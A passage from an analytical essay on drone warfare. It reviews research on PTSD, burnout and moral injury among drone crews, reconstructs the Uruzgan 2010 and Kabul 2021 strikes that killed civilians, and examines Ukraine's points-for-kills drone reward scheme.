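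It also can't show which causes the other. Feeling responsible for a death may bring on PTSD, but PTSD may also make people blame themselves more. The *DSM-5* lists distorted self-blame as a symptom, so an operator who already has PTSD may feel responsible for a strike that he would not otherwise have blamed himself for. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking crews about responsibility soon after each strike and measuring symptoms months later. The number of bystander deaths that someone reports witnessing is less prone to this problem, although people who are suffering may also remember more of them.

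These results seem to conflict with what crews say when asked about stress in general. In both the 2010 and 2012 surveys, Chappelle and colleagues asked people to name their three greatest sources of stress at work. They named long hours, changing shifts and understaffing, and in 2012 they added paperwork and other extra duties. No one listed combat or firing weapons among the top stressors.

Both findings can be true, because bad shifts affect almost everyone in a unit and so will top any list of complaints, while a strike that kills a child affects a few people very badly. A pilot who has just worked a month of nights might well write down "nights" even if he dreams about one particular strike. The question was also about stress at work, which may lead people to think of their schedules before they think of the people killed in strikes.

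### Shifts, burnout and cynicism

Studies outside the United States also found more exhaustion and low mood than PTSD. In a British survey, *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators*, nobody had probable PTSD, but 30 per cent of operators had milder symptoms that were likely to interfere with their work. Forty-one per cent drank at potentially hazardous levels, 20 per cent had at least moderate symptoms of depression, and 70 per cent said psychological symptoms significantly impaired how they functioned. Even so, they were at no greater risk of mental health problems than other groups in the British forces. The stressors they mentioned most were the timing of the work and shift patterns.

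For *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (2016), Gal, Shelef and colleagues gave questionnaires to 41 Israeli operators at one air force base and found no clinical PTSD. Operators with more than three years in the job averaged 5.7 on a 63-point depression scale and newer ones averaged 2.6, both in the normal range. The 32 operators who had been in combat did not differ significantly from the nine who had not, though a comparison with nine people could miss even a large difference. Gal and colleagues suggest that the more senior operators were worn out by their careers rather than by what they had seen. They also admit that in such a small community some people may not have trusted the promise of anonymity.

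The individual answers in the 2014 American survey fit this picture. The table shows how many people rated a symptom as at least moderate.

| Symptom in the past month | Whole sample | The 47 people at the PTSD threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble falling or staying asleep | 32% | 89% |
| Irritability or angry outbursts | 14% | 79% |
| Feeling distant or cut off from other people | 14% | 91% |
| Emotional numbness, or no loving feelings for those close to them | 8% | 62% |
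| Avoiding thoughts, talk or feelings about a stressful military experience | 7% | 72% |
| Disturbing memories, thoughts or images of such an experience | 7% | 66% |

Chappelle and colleagues describe the middle column as operators below the threshold, but its percentages match the full sample of 1,084. Trouble sleeping is more than four times as common as disturbing memories. Someone who moves from day to night shifts every month will sleep badly whatever the job. Four in five respondents did not work ordinary day shifts, and in the companion paper those on evening or night shifts were about twice as likely to report high distress.

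Long hours predicted PTSD symptoms in both the 2014 and the 2019 surveys. In the 2014 survey, people who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely to reach the threshold, although with only 47 cases the true figure could be anywhere from just over 1 to about 5. Tiredness may explain this, but so may the extra time spent in the container watching people get hurt, and the surveys can't separate the two.

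Burnout is a state of exhaustion and disillusionment with work. In 2011 Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas surveyed 296 Predator and Reaper operators. Between 14 and 26 per cent had high levels of exhaustion, meaning they felt burned out, emotionally drained or used up at least once a week. Between 7 and 17 per cent had high levels of cynicism. *Many RPA Operators Feel under High Stress*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an Air Force survey of more than 800 people. Nearly half reported high stress, which they linked more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat.

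The survey measured cynicism by how often people felt cynical about their work or doubted that it mattered. This is different from the detachment that Alston warned about, though the two sound similar. A high score might come from an operator who has stopped caring whom he kills, or from one who cares a great deal and has come to doubt that the strikes do any good. The second operator is morally engaged, and his cynicism may be a result of that. A survey would need questions about the victims to detect indifference towards them.

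There is also evidence that cynicism in drone units does not come mainly from killing. An early Air Force study described by Wallace and Costello compared crews of armed drones, crews of unarmed surveillance drones and airmen with no combat role. The unarmed crews had the highest rates of exhaustion and cynicism. They more often reported stresses such as long commutes, poor facilities and stalled careers.

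Xue and colleagues state that crews who carry out strikes have more guilt and burnout than those who only watch. But a main source they cite for this is the Army records study, which measured neither guilt nor burnout and did not separate the two roles. People who fire missiles may plausibly feel more guilt, but that still needs to be tested with a survey that compares the roles directly.

### Direct measures of moral injury

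Measuring PTSD and burnout is an indirect way to study conscience. Measuring moral injury is more direct, but for a long time nobody had done it in drone crews. Wallace and Costello searched for studies in 2017 and found none, although they thought some of the crews' work could be morally injurious.

In August 2026, Air Force psychologists presented survey results from about 370 active-duty drone personnel in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026). They asked how often people had witnessed 16 types of combat event from a distance, including events involving non-combatants, enemy forces, friendly forces and a sense of responsibility. They also asked how much support people felt they had from colleagues and leaders. The outcome was moral injury, measured on a nine-item scale with three parts: having witnessed wrongs, having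 done wrong oneself, and feeling betrayed.

The analysis measured how much of the variation in moral injury each factor explained after accounting for the others. Witnessed combat explained about twice as much as social support. Events involving non-combatants and events that made people feel responsible had the strongest effects, especially on the part of the moral injury scale about witnessing wrongs. Social support mattered mainly for feelings of betrayal, and support from leaders mattered more than support from colleagues.

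This agrees closely with the 2019 survey. Bystanders and responsibility rank highest in both, although one study measured PTSD and the other moral injury. Both studies come from the same Air Force school, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different teams had studied different forces.

Part of the result also follows from the questions. People can report witnessing something wrong on a mission only if they witnessed something, so those who have seen more non-combatants die will tend to score higher on that part of the scale. But they also have to believe that what they saw was wrong. That makes the scale a better measure of moral judgment than a PTSD checklist, which would record a crew member's nightmares but not her opinion of the strike.

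Colon Rivera and colleagues also tested whether support softens the effect of witnessed combat, for example whether a bystander's death weighs less on someone with a supportive commander. They found such interactions two to three times as often as chance would produce, but the effects were weak and did not all go in the expected direction. The comparison with chance also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They ran 128 analyses on the same people, and one of the four outcomes is the overall score for the other three, so a single fluke could appear several times.

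The odd patterns may have appeared because the people with the worst experiences had already left the Air Force, which would affect every survey of serving crews. If ten sensor operators took part in a bad strike and four resigned within a year, a survey two years later would cover only the six who could bear to stay, and might show them to be in fairly good health. The Air Force might then wrongly conclude that the strike did little harm, or critics might wrongly conclude that the crew felt little about it.

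### From distress to moral engagement

In the 2019 survey, crew members' symptoms depended on how many bystanders they had seen die. This pattern is better evidence of moral engagement than any overall rate of distress. A crew member who treated the people on his screen as characters in a game could still be tired from night shifts or bored by a job he found pointless, but there is no obvious reason why his symptoms would depend on the number of bystander deaths. The pattern suggests that at least some crew members react to the deaths they see on screen as the deaths of real people.

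The surveys measure what crews feel and, through the moral injury scale, some of their moral judgment. They don't measure what crews notice, so a worse camera could lower a unit's rate of guilt by hiding its mistakes. People can also feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong, because they blame themselves for deaths they could not have prevented.

These surveys did not link people's answers to what they did on missions, so it is unknown whether operators who feel guilty act with more restraint. An operator who feels guilty about one strike may look more carefully before the next and speak up sooner. He may also learn to avoid thinking about it, as nearly three quarters of the people who met the PTSD threshold did in the 2014 survey.

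The opposite inference, from a low rate of PTSD to indifference, is even weaker. Crews are in no danger themselves, and under the older criteria that Chappelle and colleagues used in 2014, a PTSD diagnosis required intense fear, helplessness or horror at the time of the event. A doctor who cares about her patients' families may spend thirty years telling them that someone has died without ever developing PTSD.

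The checklists are also bad at detecting indifference. None of the 17 questions in the 2014 survey asked about guilt or shame, so an operator who was tormented by guilt but slept well and had no flashbacks would have been counted as healthy. Emotional numbness counts as a symptom, so a crew member who had stopped feeling anything for other people would score higher than one who hadn't. If screens did make people numb, the rate of PTSD symptoms might go up.

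Selection could also explain the low rates. In Israel only a small share of trainees qualify as drone operators, and air forces screen aircrew of all kinds. Gal and colleagues note that Wood's team gave this explanation for finding no PTSD cases. If selection is the reason, pilots of crewed aircraft should also have low rates, and they do. In Kieffer and Stahlman's records, both drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft were healthier than other Air Force personnel. Working through a screen may still have an effect, but selection could explain the pilots' low rates without one.

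The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to study the mental health of people who operate or support drones in combat, which may produce better evidence. Task & Purpose identifies the requirement as Section 737 of the bill. In an earlier House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*, Horsford asked for a study of PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury, and the final bill lists the same five problems.

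Horsford represents Nevada, where many of the crews work. According to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025), the study must cover shift work and lost sleep, the remote witnessing of killing, exposure to civilian casualties, and "emotional disengagement and isolation". It must include the analysts who interpret the images, whom most earlier surveys left out, and compare drone personnel with aircrew who have been in combat and with people in combat jobs on the ground. The Pentagon has a year to send the unclassified results to Congress. The bill had not yet passed on 10 December 2025 but was law by the end of January 2026, so the deadline falls around the end of 2026.

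The comparison groups should help separate the effects of the screen from those of military life in general. Asking about emotional disengagement is also new, but the study will treat it as a health problem, and crew members who feel detached may not think anything is wrong. A drone researcher told DefenseScoop that the work will mostly examine past long-range missions like those the United States flew after 2001, because American forces have little experience with the short-range FPV drones used in Ukraine. The published list does not include how often crews questioned a target, asked for more time or called off a strike. To learn whether the crew members who feel the most also show the most restraint, researchers would have to match each person's answers with their mission records and follow them after they leave.

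## Two strikes in which watchers misread what they saw: Uruzgan 2010 and Kabul 2021

Two American strikes in Afghanistan provide better evidence of how accurately drone crews interpret what they see than the surveys do. In both, people watched civilians on screens for hours and became convinced that those civilians were about to attack American forces.

The first strike took place in Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010. Major General Timothy McHale led the US Army's investigation, which produced a file of more than 2,000 pages. David Cloud of the Los Angeles Times reconstructed the strike in April 2011, and *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the crew's recorded conversations. According to *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), this is the only public record of an armed drone's crew during a live operation. The geographer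 Derek Gregory has compared the transcript with the rest of McHale's file in a long essay that begins with *Under Afghan Skies (1)* (Geographical Imaginations). The military never released the drone's video, and the file lacks most of the typed messages and any interview with the sensor operator.

### The vehicles near Khod

At about 3 a.m., helicopters landed a 12-man US Special Forces team and some 50 Afghan soldiers and police near the village of Khod, where they planned to look for a bomb factory. They had to wait for daylight before searching. Meanwhile, they intercepted radio messages calling Taliban fighters to gather for an attack. The team had been in 22 firefights in the area on its previous tour.

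Just before 5 a.m., a crewed AC-130 gunship found vehicles five or six kilometres to the north. *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020) describes what followed. The gunship's infra-red sensors showed the passengers only as hot spots, but the air controller, a sergeant who relayed messages between the ground commander and the aircraft, immediately called the vehicles "bad". The gunship's commander asked a Predator crew in Nevada to take a closer look. At 5:12, three minutes after the Predator's pilot reported seeing one of the vehicles, the controller said they needed to destroy the vehicles and everyone with them.

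The gunship left at 5:34, low on fuel. From then on, the people involved depended on one another for different parts of the picture.

| Who | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ground commander and air controller, at Khod | The pilot's radio reports and intercepted Taliban messages | The video and the typed messages |
| Predator crew, in Nevada | The best video, the radio and typed messages | Sound from around the vehicles |
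| Video analysts ("screeners"), in Florida | The same video in poorer quality, and typed messages | Radio contact with the ground force |
| Special Forces operations centre, in Kandahar | The video, typed messages and digital maps | A quick way to call the ground commander |

The rules allowed the ground commander to strike before an attack began if the people in the vehicles showed "hostile intent". Holder explains that the crew looked for three things that would support a finding of hostile intent: weapons, men of fighting age, and movements that looked tactical.

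### Reports of children

Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* traces how reports of seeing children passed from one group to the next. At 5:36 the screeners typed that they saw at least one child near one of the vehicles. The sensor operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles. Two minutes later, the screeners reported two children, and the pilot told the air controller about two "possible" children. The word "possible" does not appear in the messages as an intelligence sergeant later read them to McHale's team, but the sergeant maintained that every such report before the strike had been only a possibility.

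At 5:41, after seeing what looked like a scuffle, the pilot reported the possible use of human shields without consulting the screeners. The report gave the ground force a reason to think that if children were there, the adults were Taliban.

Nearly two hours later, the pilot passed on the screeners' count of 21 men of fighting age, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about 12, and the pilot told the controller "early teens". The screeners agreed, then revised their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Nobody had completely withdrawn the original report, but the final version the ground commander heard had one potential fighter in place of the two possible children.

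The screeners made mistakes too, since there were women in the vehicles and they had counted none.

### Reports of weapons

The crew also searched for weapons. The pilot told McHale that they had seen long cylindrical objects about 200 times. He then estimated about 30 weapons, before conceding that the screeners had made only one or two definite identifications. McHale counted three identifications in more than three and a half hours, and these may have been of the same weapon. Rifles are common in rural Afghanistan, so finding a few among so many men was weak evidence of an attack.

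The crew did not treat a lack of visible weapons as evidence of innocence. When the sensor operator noticed cold patches on the men's chests, the pilot suggested that they were hiding weapons under their clothes. When the men got out without rifles, the crew supposed that they had left them in the vehicles. Holder writes that the passengers had no weapons.

### A change of direction

According to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, which reprints the opening of Cloud's article, the vehicles stopped at 6:15 and the pilot reported 18 people getting out. They prayed, as devout Muslims do at dawn, and a crew member said this was what the Taliban did.

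Shortly before 7 a.m., two fighter jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. At 7:08 the pilot told the controller that he couldn't tell whether they were leaving or trying to attack from the side. The screeners were more certain. They typed that the vehicles seemed to be leaving, and then that they were too far away to outflank anyone. The crew's intelligence coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell, and the pilot never passed on the screeners' assessment. He later said that the conservative call was the one that kept American troops safe.

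Soon after 8 a.m., a military lawyer in Kandahar, Captain Brad Cowan, watched the video, saw no hostile act or intent, and advised against an airstrike. The officers there decided to have helicopters stop the vehicles so that troops could search them and question the passengers. The ground commander didn't know about this plan, and after more intercepted messages he had concluded that the vehicles were completing an encirclement of his force. He said he told Kandahar he was going to attack, but the officers there said they would have stopped him if he had told them. McHale's team could not check whether he had, because its copies of the commander's reports ended at 6:50.

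At 8:46 two crewed Kiowa helicopters destroyed all three vehicles; the Predator did not fire. An officer on McHale's team said the vehicles were then about 15 kilometres from Khod, while Holder gives 21. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

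### The dead and the investigation's findings

Most of the passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic minority that the Taliban had persecuted. They included men looking for work in Iran, students, shopkeepers, and families going to see doctors or relatives. They were travelling together for safety.

Elders from the victims' villages named 23 dead, while Holder says the American investigation identified only 15 or 16. The US Army nevertheless paid compensation for 23 deaths. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 killed and 12 injured. The compensation makes the higher figure more credible, but Gregory considers the exact number still unclear.

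McHale called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the vehicles were harmless. One of his investigators identified 19 passages in the transcript in which the crew seemed determined to confirm a target, and 13 in which they altered the screeners' assessments. McHale blamed a "Top Gun" mentality among crews at the base. Like Alston's "PlayStation mentality," the term describes an eagerness to kill, but it compares the crews to fighter pilots, who are physically present.

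The crew's commanding officer replied that the eager talk had stayed on the intercom and that the air controller had been keen to strike first. The record supports his claim about the controller. But over the radio, the pilot softened a report of children and withheld the screeners' view that the vehicles were leaving, so the crew's expectations did affect what the ground commander heard.

McHale also criticised the command posts. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. McHale found no breach of the laws of war, which Holder sees as part of the problem. Holder argues that the people involved concentrated on meeting the legal conditions for a strike and never seriously asked whether the passengers might be ordinary travellers.

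### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

On 29 August 2021, three days after an attack at Kabul airport killed 13 Americans, US forces followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation, but the watchers believed he was preparing another attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a US Central Command team in Qatar built this case over eight hours. A drone strike then killed Ahmadi and nine other people.

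CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, lists the dead as Ahmadi, his children aged 20, 16 and 10, his 30-year-old cousin, and five younger children aged two to seven.

For weeks the Pentagon defended the strike as a success despite the civilian deaths. Reporters for The New York Times reached a different conclusion by retracing Ahmadi's day. They interviewed his relatives and colleagues and obtained security-camera footage from his office, which showed him filling containers with water. They published their reconstruction on 10 September. A week later the Pentagon withdrew its defence, and the head of Central Command called the strike a "tragic mistake" (Michigan Public, 2021). The reporters had evidence that the drone's camera could not supply, including evidence of what was in the containers.

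Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike, and his team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence by any individual, but described a breakdown of the whole process, in which many people had taken part.

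Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Said's team also found evidence of a child in the video from two minutes before the strike. The people who ordered the strike had not noticed it. Said pointed out that he had weeks to study material that they had to assess in hours. His team also knew what to look for, because they knew that children had died.

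The Pentagon released only a one-page summary of its Kabul review and kept the full version classified, so people outside the government can't trace that mistake minute by minute the way they can for Uruzgan.

### Confirmation bias on a screen

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret unclear evidence as supporting it. In Uruzgan, the watchers saw vehicles driving towards Khod and interpreted this as an attack. When the same vehicles drove away, the watchers thought they were attacking from the side. An investigator later asked what the travellers could have done to avoid the strike, and the air controller said they could have gone north.

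Watching for longer can make a misreading worse. An observation should change someone's mind only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another. Suppose a watcher thinks a group of men are equally likely to be insurgents or travellers, then sees them do six things that either group would do, such as praying or posting a lookout. The odds should stay even. If he wrongly treats each action as twice as likely among insurgents, the odds double six times, to 64 to 1. He may feel that he has been patient and thorough, but the extra observations have only made him more confident in his mistake.

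These two strikes limit the argument that drone crews see accurately because they watch for so long. Neal Scheuneman's crews had weeks or months to learn a man's routine, but the crews in the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes had only hours and began with a strong suspicion.

### What the screen contributed

Poor video quality made that suspicion hard to correct. Infra-red video showed bodies as patches of heat, without the colours that later made the helicopter crews stop. The military also compressed the video to send it across its networks, and it sometimes froze.

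The view was also narrow. A safety observer in Nevada compared it to looking through a drinking straw. The sensor operator mostly kept the camera on the lead pickup, where the passengers in the open back were all male, while the women and children were in the other two vehicles.

The crew could not hear the passengers either. They did have the Taliban's intercepted radio messages, which the watchers wrongly connected to the people on the screen. The ground commander told McHale that every message had a matching movement on the ground. The watchers also could not ask the passengers who they were, and the passengers could not explain themselves because they did not know anyone suspected them.

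Still, people watching the video drew different conclusions. The screeners were also in the United States and had worse video than the crew, but they reported children and thought the vehicles were leaving. Captain Cowan, the lawyer, also had a poor picture, and he reasoned that if the screeners could recognise a child in it, the child must be fairly young. The crew had treated the poor picture as a reason to doubt that there was a child.

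This comparison is the best evidence that the screen was not the main cause. It is not a controlled experiment, because the screeners were specialists and the crew were not. The lead screener was also a civilian contractor (Los Angeles Times, 2011), and she told investigators that her employer's position made her cautious about what she reported. But neither physical distance nor the screen can explain why she and the crew disagreed.

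### What the mission contributed

Unlike the screeners, the crew heard by radio from soldiers who expected an attack. The pilot told McHale that he experienced events "along with the guys on the ground". So the radio made the crew feel close to the troops but not to the passengers, whom they saw only as silent figures.

Time pressure probably mattered more in Kabul, where another bombing seemed possible, than in Uruzgan, where the vehicles were driving away. But those involved in the Uruzgan strike disagreed about how much time they had. The ground commander thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while one of the helicopter pilots estimated about three hours. A colonel at Bagram, who urged Kandahar to strike, believed the vehicles were getting closer, although an icon on his video screen showed which way they were heading.

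Dividing the work across several places made these mistakes harder to correct. The pilot decided which of the screeners' doubts reached the ground, and the screeners could not hear what he said. The ground commander had requested air support as a precaution, but the helicopter crews heard that American troops were already in combat. Each person could reasonably think that somebody else had checked the facts, which is a practical danger of what Bandura called diffusion of responsibility.

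### The same mistakes from cockpits and on the ground

Crewed aircraft have also killed large numbers of civilians in Afghanistan. In May 2009, fighter jets and a B-1 bomber supporting troops near the village of Granai killed at least 26 civilians and perhaps as many as 147. In Uruzgan, the gunship's commander was ready to attack, and the crews of the helicopters that fired saw the coloured clothing only after they had opened fire.

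In Kunduz in September 2009, the pilots of two F-15s saw crowds around a pair of stolen fuel tankers on their cockpit screens and suggested flying low to scatter them. A German commander about 10 kilometres away overruled them and ordered the strike. Estimates of the number of civilians killed range from 60 to more than 140. The pilots, watching on screens, were more accurate and more cautious than the officer on the ground.

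Ground troops misread people too. According to interviews with coalition soldiers that Gregory cites, those new to an area were more likely to see hostile intent in harmless behaviour. Towards the end of a tour, soldiers became less willing to take risks and more likely to use force when unsure. The air controller in Uruzgan was on his last mission before going home, though nobody can tell whether this affected him.

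These cases show that misidentification can happen without a drone, but they do not show that drones are as safe as other aircraft. A 2013 study by Larry Lewis, using military data from Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, found drone strikes ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by conventional aircraft. The difference could come from the missions drones flew as well as from how their crews saw the ground. Drones released 278 of the 5,102 bombs and missiles coalition aircraft used in 2010. If each drone weapon was ten times as likely to harm civilians, and every harmful strike hurt the same number of people, crewed aircraft would still have caused nearly two thirds of the civilian casualties.

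A drone strike in 2011 also killed American troops by mistake (Los Angeles Times, *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*). Indifference to Afghan lives can't explain that mistake, because the people watching were trying to protect the troops they killed.

### Which part of moral engagement failed

In Uruzgan, the Predator crew and the ground commander did not recognise the passengers as civilians. In Kabul, the people who ordered the strike missed a child on the video. The screeners in the Uruzgan case did notice children and reported them, but other people explained the reports away, so a sharper camera might not have been enough to prevent that strike.

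The Uruzgan crew also showed little concern for the people on the screen. As the vehicles crossed a river, the pilot said he hoped the passengers would drown. He believed they were Taliban, so the remark doesn't show how he would have felt about people he knew to be civilians. But someone looking forward to a strike has less reason to search for evidence against it, so the crew's hostility may have both resulted from the mistake and helped prolong it.

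Judgment varied from person to person. The air controller was prepared to treat a 12-year-old as a fighter. Captain Cowan gave weight to the reports of children and came to the right conclusion before the strike, but his advice did not reach the man who ordered it.

The ground commander waited almost four hours before he attacked, and McHale praised his patience. But the wait did not correct his mistake, because the people he relied on were still telling him that the vehicles were a threat. The officers in Kandahar planned to stop and search the vehicles, which would have given the passengers their first chance to say who they were.

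## Ukraine's drone pilots and the points they earn for kills

Ukrainian drone pilots also kill people they see on a screen, but within reach of Russian weapons. Since August 2024, their government has awarded their units points for confirmed hits. Units spend the points in an online weapons store, and a monthly league table ranks the top ten. Alston's "PlayStation mentality" was a guess about how operators' attitudes might change, whereas game-like scoring is official policy in Ukraine.

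### The pilot's view and the pilot's danger

An FPV drone carries a camera and explosives, and its pilot steers it into the target by watching live video. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a republished Washington Post report, describes a strike by Ukraine's Spartan Brigade in April 2026. A Russian soldier in a field noticed the drone only when it had almost reached him. The pilot's video showed him panic, throw his hands above his head and start to run before it cut out. A surveillance drone then filmed his body and zoomed in on his face. The Post could not verify the brigade's videos.

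An FPV drone's camera gets closer to its target than a Predator's, but only for the last few moments before the explosion destroys the camera. It therefore never shows what the strike did, and someone has to use another drone to find out.

Crews who kill through screens don't all behave alike. According to The Times' *Inside Ukraine's deadly drone war*, crews of the Vampire, a heavy drone that drops bombs, follow a precise set of instructions, while first-person-view (FPV) drone crews talk in a rush. One FPV co-pilot shouted "yes" again and again as his pilot closed in on a man who had stood up in his foxhole with his rifle. Both crews were working remotely, so the difference may come from the task, since steering at a person who can move is more exciting than working through a checklist.

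In May 2025 one brigade, the Birds of the Magyar, hit about 6,500 targets, including 2,221 Russian soldiers. That is roughly 210 targets a day. The Ukrainian outlet hromadske interviewed Oleksandr Vovchenko, who drops explosives from a small Mavic drone and reportedly had 700 confirmed hits in two and a half years, or about three every four days. He must have flown more often than that, since some flights miss.

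By May 2026, drones made movement deadly in a zone 18 to 24 miles (about 30 to 40 kilometres) wide along the front. A Vampire can fly up to 19 miles, so its crew can stay well out of rifle range but not out of range of Russian drones. Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) reports that an elite Russian unit called Rubikon tracks and kills Ukrainian operators because a pilot is harder to replace than a drone. Ukraine also targets Russian operators, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* reports that killing one earns twice as many points as killing an ordinary infantryman.

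Drone crews in Nevada work through a screen and are physically safe, so it is hard to tell which of the two affects them. Ukraine's FPV pilots also work through a screen, but they are in danger themselves. If a screen is enough to make killing feel unreal, these pilots should be about as detached as the Nevada crews, but if safety is the cause, they should be less detached.

Enemark's argument about killing without risk leads to a different prediction. An FPV pilot can tell himself "it was him or me", so killing should trouble him less than it troubles an operator in Nevada. But the pilot is also in danger himself, and that fear can cause PTSD. A survey that measured only PTSD could therefore find high rates even if Enemark were right about guilt. The two groups also differ because Ukrainian pilots are defending their own country, and some have lost friends in the war.

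### How a hit becomes a new drone

The scheme is called Army of Drones Bonus, and its points are called ePoints. A unit submits video of a strike through DELTA, the Ukrainian military's digital battlefield system. Analysts in Kyiv then check the footage, including its time stamps, and decide whether the target was hit or destroyed. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos. The unit can spend its points in the online store, Brave1 Market, and the state pays the manufacturer. The first unit to order this way, in August 2025, received its drones six days later, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*.

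Points belong to the unit and buy equipment, so the pilot doesn't receive money for a kill under this scheme. The points matter more than a score in a game, because a unit that runs out of drones is in danger. The army also still supplies drones in the usual way.

The government changes the point values as Russian tactics change. The table draws on the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* (July 2025) and DT Next's *Gamifying the war*, which republishes a New York Times report from autumn 2025. The last row comes from *Five Times More Motivation* (Bondarenko, 2026), a Russian-language article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus.

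| Reported in | Killing an infantryman | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 6 points, up from 2 | Capturing a soldier: ten times the points for killing one. Tank: 40 if destroyed, 20 if damaged. Rocket launcher: up to 50 |
| Autumn 2025 | 12 points | Wounding a soldier: 8. Capturing one: 120. Drone pilot: 25 if killed, 15 if wounded. Tank: unchanged. Rocket launcher: up to 70 |
| May 2026 | Classified | Drone pilots: twice as much as infantrymen |
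| December 2026 | Not given | Jet-powered attack drones: five times as much as the ordinary propeller-driven Shahed |

The sources disagree about when the value of a kill rose from 6 to 12 points. Firstpost's *How Ukraine rewards troops engaged in war* (2025), which summarises the New York Times report, dates the increase to May 2025. The Washington Post dates it to that autumn, which fits better with the BBC's figure of 6 points in July.

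In June 2025 a basic attack drone cost 1.3 points, one with a thermal camera cost 4.5, and a Vampire drone cost 43. At those prices, the 12 points for a kill would buy nine basic drones, and the 120 points for a prisoner would buy 92.

Nearly all drone units now take part. In July 2025 Litnarovych and Frolova (2025), in *Ukraine Launches Combat E-Points System*, put the number at more than 400 units, or about 95 per cent of those that fly drones. An official quoted by NTSA, an American association for military training and simulation, gave a lower share of about 75 per cent at around the same time. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, reported in June 2026 that more than 400 combat units had joined the updated programme. They had used it to order equipment worth over 33 billion hryvnias. By November, orders through the store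 had passed $2 billion, according to Mukhina (2026), in *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s unique 1,800-item weapons store?*

Units can also earn points without killing anyone, by flying reconnaissance, carrying supplies or evacuating people. The ministry has since extended the scheme to snipers, army aviation and the mobile teams that shoot down drones, as it announced in *Updated e-Points system*. A sniper who earns points has the same incentive as an FPV pilot but doesn't work through a video link, so comparing the two could show whether points affect people differently when they kill through a camera.

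### Whether points change what pilots do

Mykhailo Fedorov, who devised the scheme as minister of digital transformation and is now defence minister, told the BBC that when the ministry changes the point values, "we can see how motivation changes". According to the official quoted by NTSA, raising the value of a soldier to six points doubled Russian personnel losses in one month.

That comparison has no control group. If Firstpost has the date right, the increase came in October 2024, and Russian losses usually rise in autumn and winter because soldiers have less foliage to hide in. During the scheme, Russia also moved vehicles back from the front and sent small groups of men forward on foot, so pilots had more people and fewer tanks to attack. The count could also rise without any extra deaths, because units have more reason to film and report a kill when it earns them points.

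The government could probably test this with its own records. NDTV's *Killing For Points On Ukraine's Front Line* (2025), an AFP report, explains that officials can set different values for different parts of the front. If they raised the value of a target in only one sector, they could compare that sector with similar ones over the same weeks.

Soldiers disagree about how much the points matter. Rubik, a 22-year-old pilot whom AFP identifies by his call sign, said infantry earned the most points, "so everyone is focusing on destroying manpower". Stun, a drone commander in the Achilles regiment, said his men went where the army needed them and didn't chase points. Both could be right if orders determine where a unit fights and points influence which target it attacks first.

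Even proof that points led to more kills would not show that pilots had become less morally engaged. The targets are enemy soldiers in a war of defence, and a pilot can think carefully about killing them and still conclude that he should kill as many as possible. Points are a greater moral concern when the action that earns the most points is not the one a careful person would choose.

### Points for prisoners

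A reward can favour sparing someone, as the points for captures show. Suppose a pilot is certain to earn 12 points by killing a soldier, but could earn 120 by getting him to surrender. If a failed attempt earns nothing, trying for the capture earns more on average as long as it succeeds more than one time in ten. If the pilot can still strike after a failed attempt, even a smaller chance is enough.

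The reason for this reward is practical. An analyst in Kyiv, whom the BBC calls Volodia, explained that Ukraine can use prisoners in exchanges. A pilot could spare a soldier for the points without caring about him at all, and the soldier would still survive.

A reward for capture helps only if the pilot can take a prisoner. An FPV drone already diving cannot guard anyone, and its pilot has little time to interpret what he sees. The soldier in the April video threw his hands above his head, which can mean surrender or just fear. Slower machines give people more opportunity to surrender. Zelensky said in April 2026 that Russian troops had surrendered a position to a force of only drones and ground robots, though the Post could not verify this.

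It is unclear whether the offer has led to more surrenders. The totals Fedorov announces combine the killed and the seriously wounded and leave out prisoners.

The army also planned to pay individual soldiers more for capturing an enemy than for killing one in close or small-arms combat. Ukrainian Land Forces' *Transformation of Ukraine's Defense Forces* lists payments of 100,000 hryvnias for each prisoner and 15,000 for each such kill.

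### Accurate counts and twisted habits

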